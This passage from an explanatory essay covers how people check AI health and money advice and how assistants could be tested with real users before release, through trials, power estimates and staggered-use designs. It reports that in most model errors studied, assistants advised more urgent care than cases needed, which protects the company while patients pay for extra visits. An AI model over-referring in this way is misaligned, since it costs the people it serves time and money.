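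Checking takes time and effort, which people interviewed by Warren and colleagues complained about. Of the 1,000 American AI users Warren and colleagues surveyed, only 14 said they always verified answers. Links also don't help when the facts are right but the advice doesn't suit the person. A lender's page can confirm that a loan costs 14% without showing that the borrower would do better to pay off their credit card in 15 months. A company that wants people to stay in the chat also has some reason to make links hard to notice.

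An assistant can leave the checking to someone who can examine the patient or hear from the partner, but referral is a safeguard only if the assistant refers the right people. Kopka and Feufel found that in 88% of the models' errors, the model advised more urgent care than the case needed. Such advice protects the company from blame for a missed emergency, while patients spend time and money on the extra visits. Telling someone who turned to AI because they couldn't afford a doctor to see one may not help at all, but giving them the address of a free clinic might.

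An assistant can also help people prepare for a medical visit. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google offered to 5,960 American adults through its health app. People who used an assistant designed for visit preparation were more likely to say they felt ready and knew what to ask than people who used an ordinary chatbot. Clinicians rated both kinds of conversation as similarly safe. Participants answered the survey right after the chat, so the trial doesn't show whether the visits went better.

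### Testing with people before release

Several of these measures had effects their designers didn't expect, which is a reason to test an assistant on people before millions use it. Bean and colleagues recommend systematically testing health care assistants with a varied group of real users before release, because exams and simulated patients didn't predict how well people would do when using them.

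Such a test would randomly assign people to the new assistant or to whatever they use now, and give them cases with known answers. The assistant would need to be right in some cases and wrong in others, so that researchers could see whether people can tell the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct choices from 43% to 48%, the test would need about 1,550 answers in each group, more than twice as many as Bean and colleagues had.

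Wang and Baiocchi propose a study design that separates the effect of first use from that of long use. Some people always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered dates. Suppose a tool raises the share of good decisions by 5 percentage points at first, but the share then falls by 8 points as people get into the habit of not checking the advice. Regular users end up 3 points worse off than people who never had the tool, although a one-day trial would have found only the 5-point gain. Researchers can also see whether people who stop using the tool have lost any skill of their own.

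Tests with real patients need more safeguards. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients with urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic described their symptoms to an AI called AMIE, while a doctor supervised in real time and was responsible for safety. Such supervision is feasible in one clinic, but repeating it for every new version of a general chatbot would be expensive.

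The main objection is that such testing is too slow. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. By then, newer models had replaced all three that they tested. Wang and Baiocchi's design assumes that the tool stays the same throughout the trial, and they note that many language models fall outside its formal scope. If a company updates its model during the trial, researchers can't easily separate the effects of the update from those of users' learning. Delaying a new model for testing could also keep people on a less safe one.

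But most of Bean and colleagues' delay came after they had collected the data. BIT recruited its participants in ten days and published the next month. Zheng and colleagues paid people £3 each for a session of about 17 minutes. For each major release, a company could recruit new participants, give them the same set of cases and have results within weeks, much as it already reruns its automated tests. It could also release a model to a random share of users first and compare their decisions with everyone else's, if those users agreed to take part.

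Advice is harder to test quickly when its results take years to appear, such as the cost of a five-year loan. A company can't wait that long before each release, but it could test which loans people choose before the release and follow the same borrowers afterwards. Its commercial reasons for refusing to run such a trial may be stronger than its practical ones. The trial can produce an embarrassing result, and a company that delays a release to run one may lose users to a competitor that doesn't.
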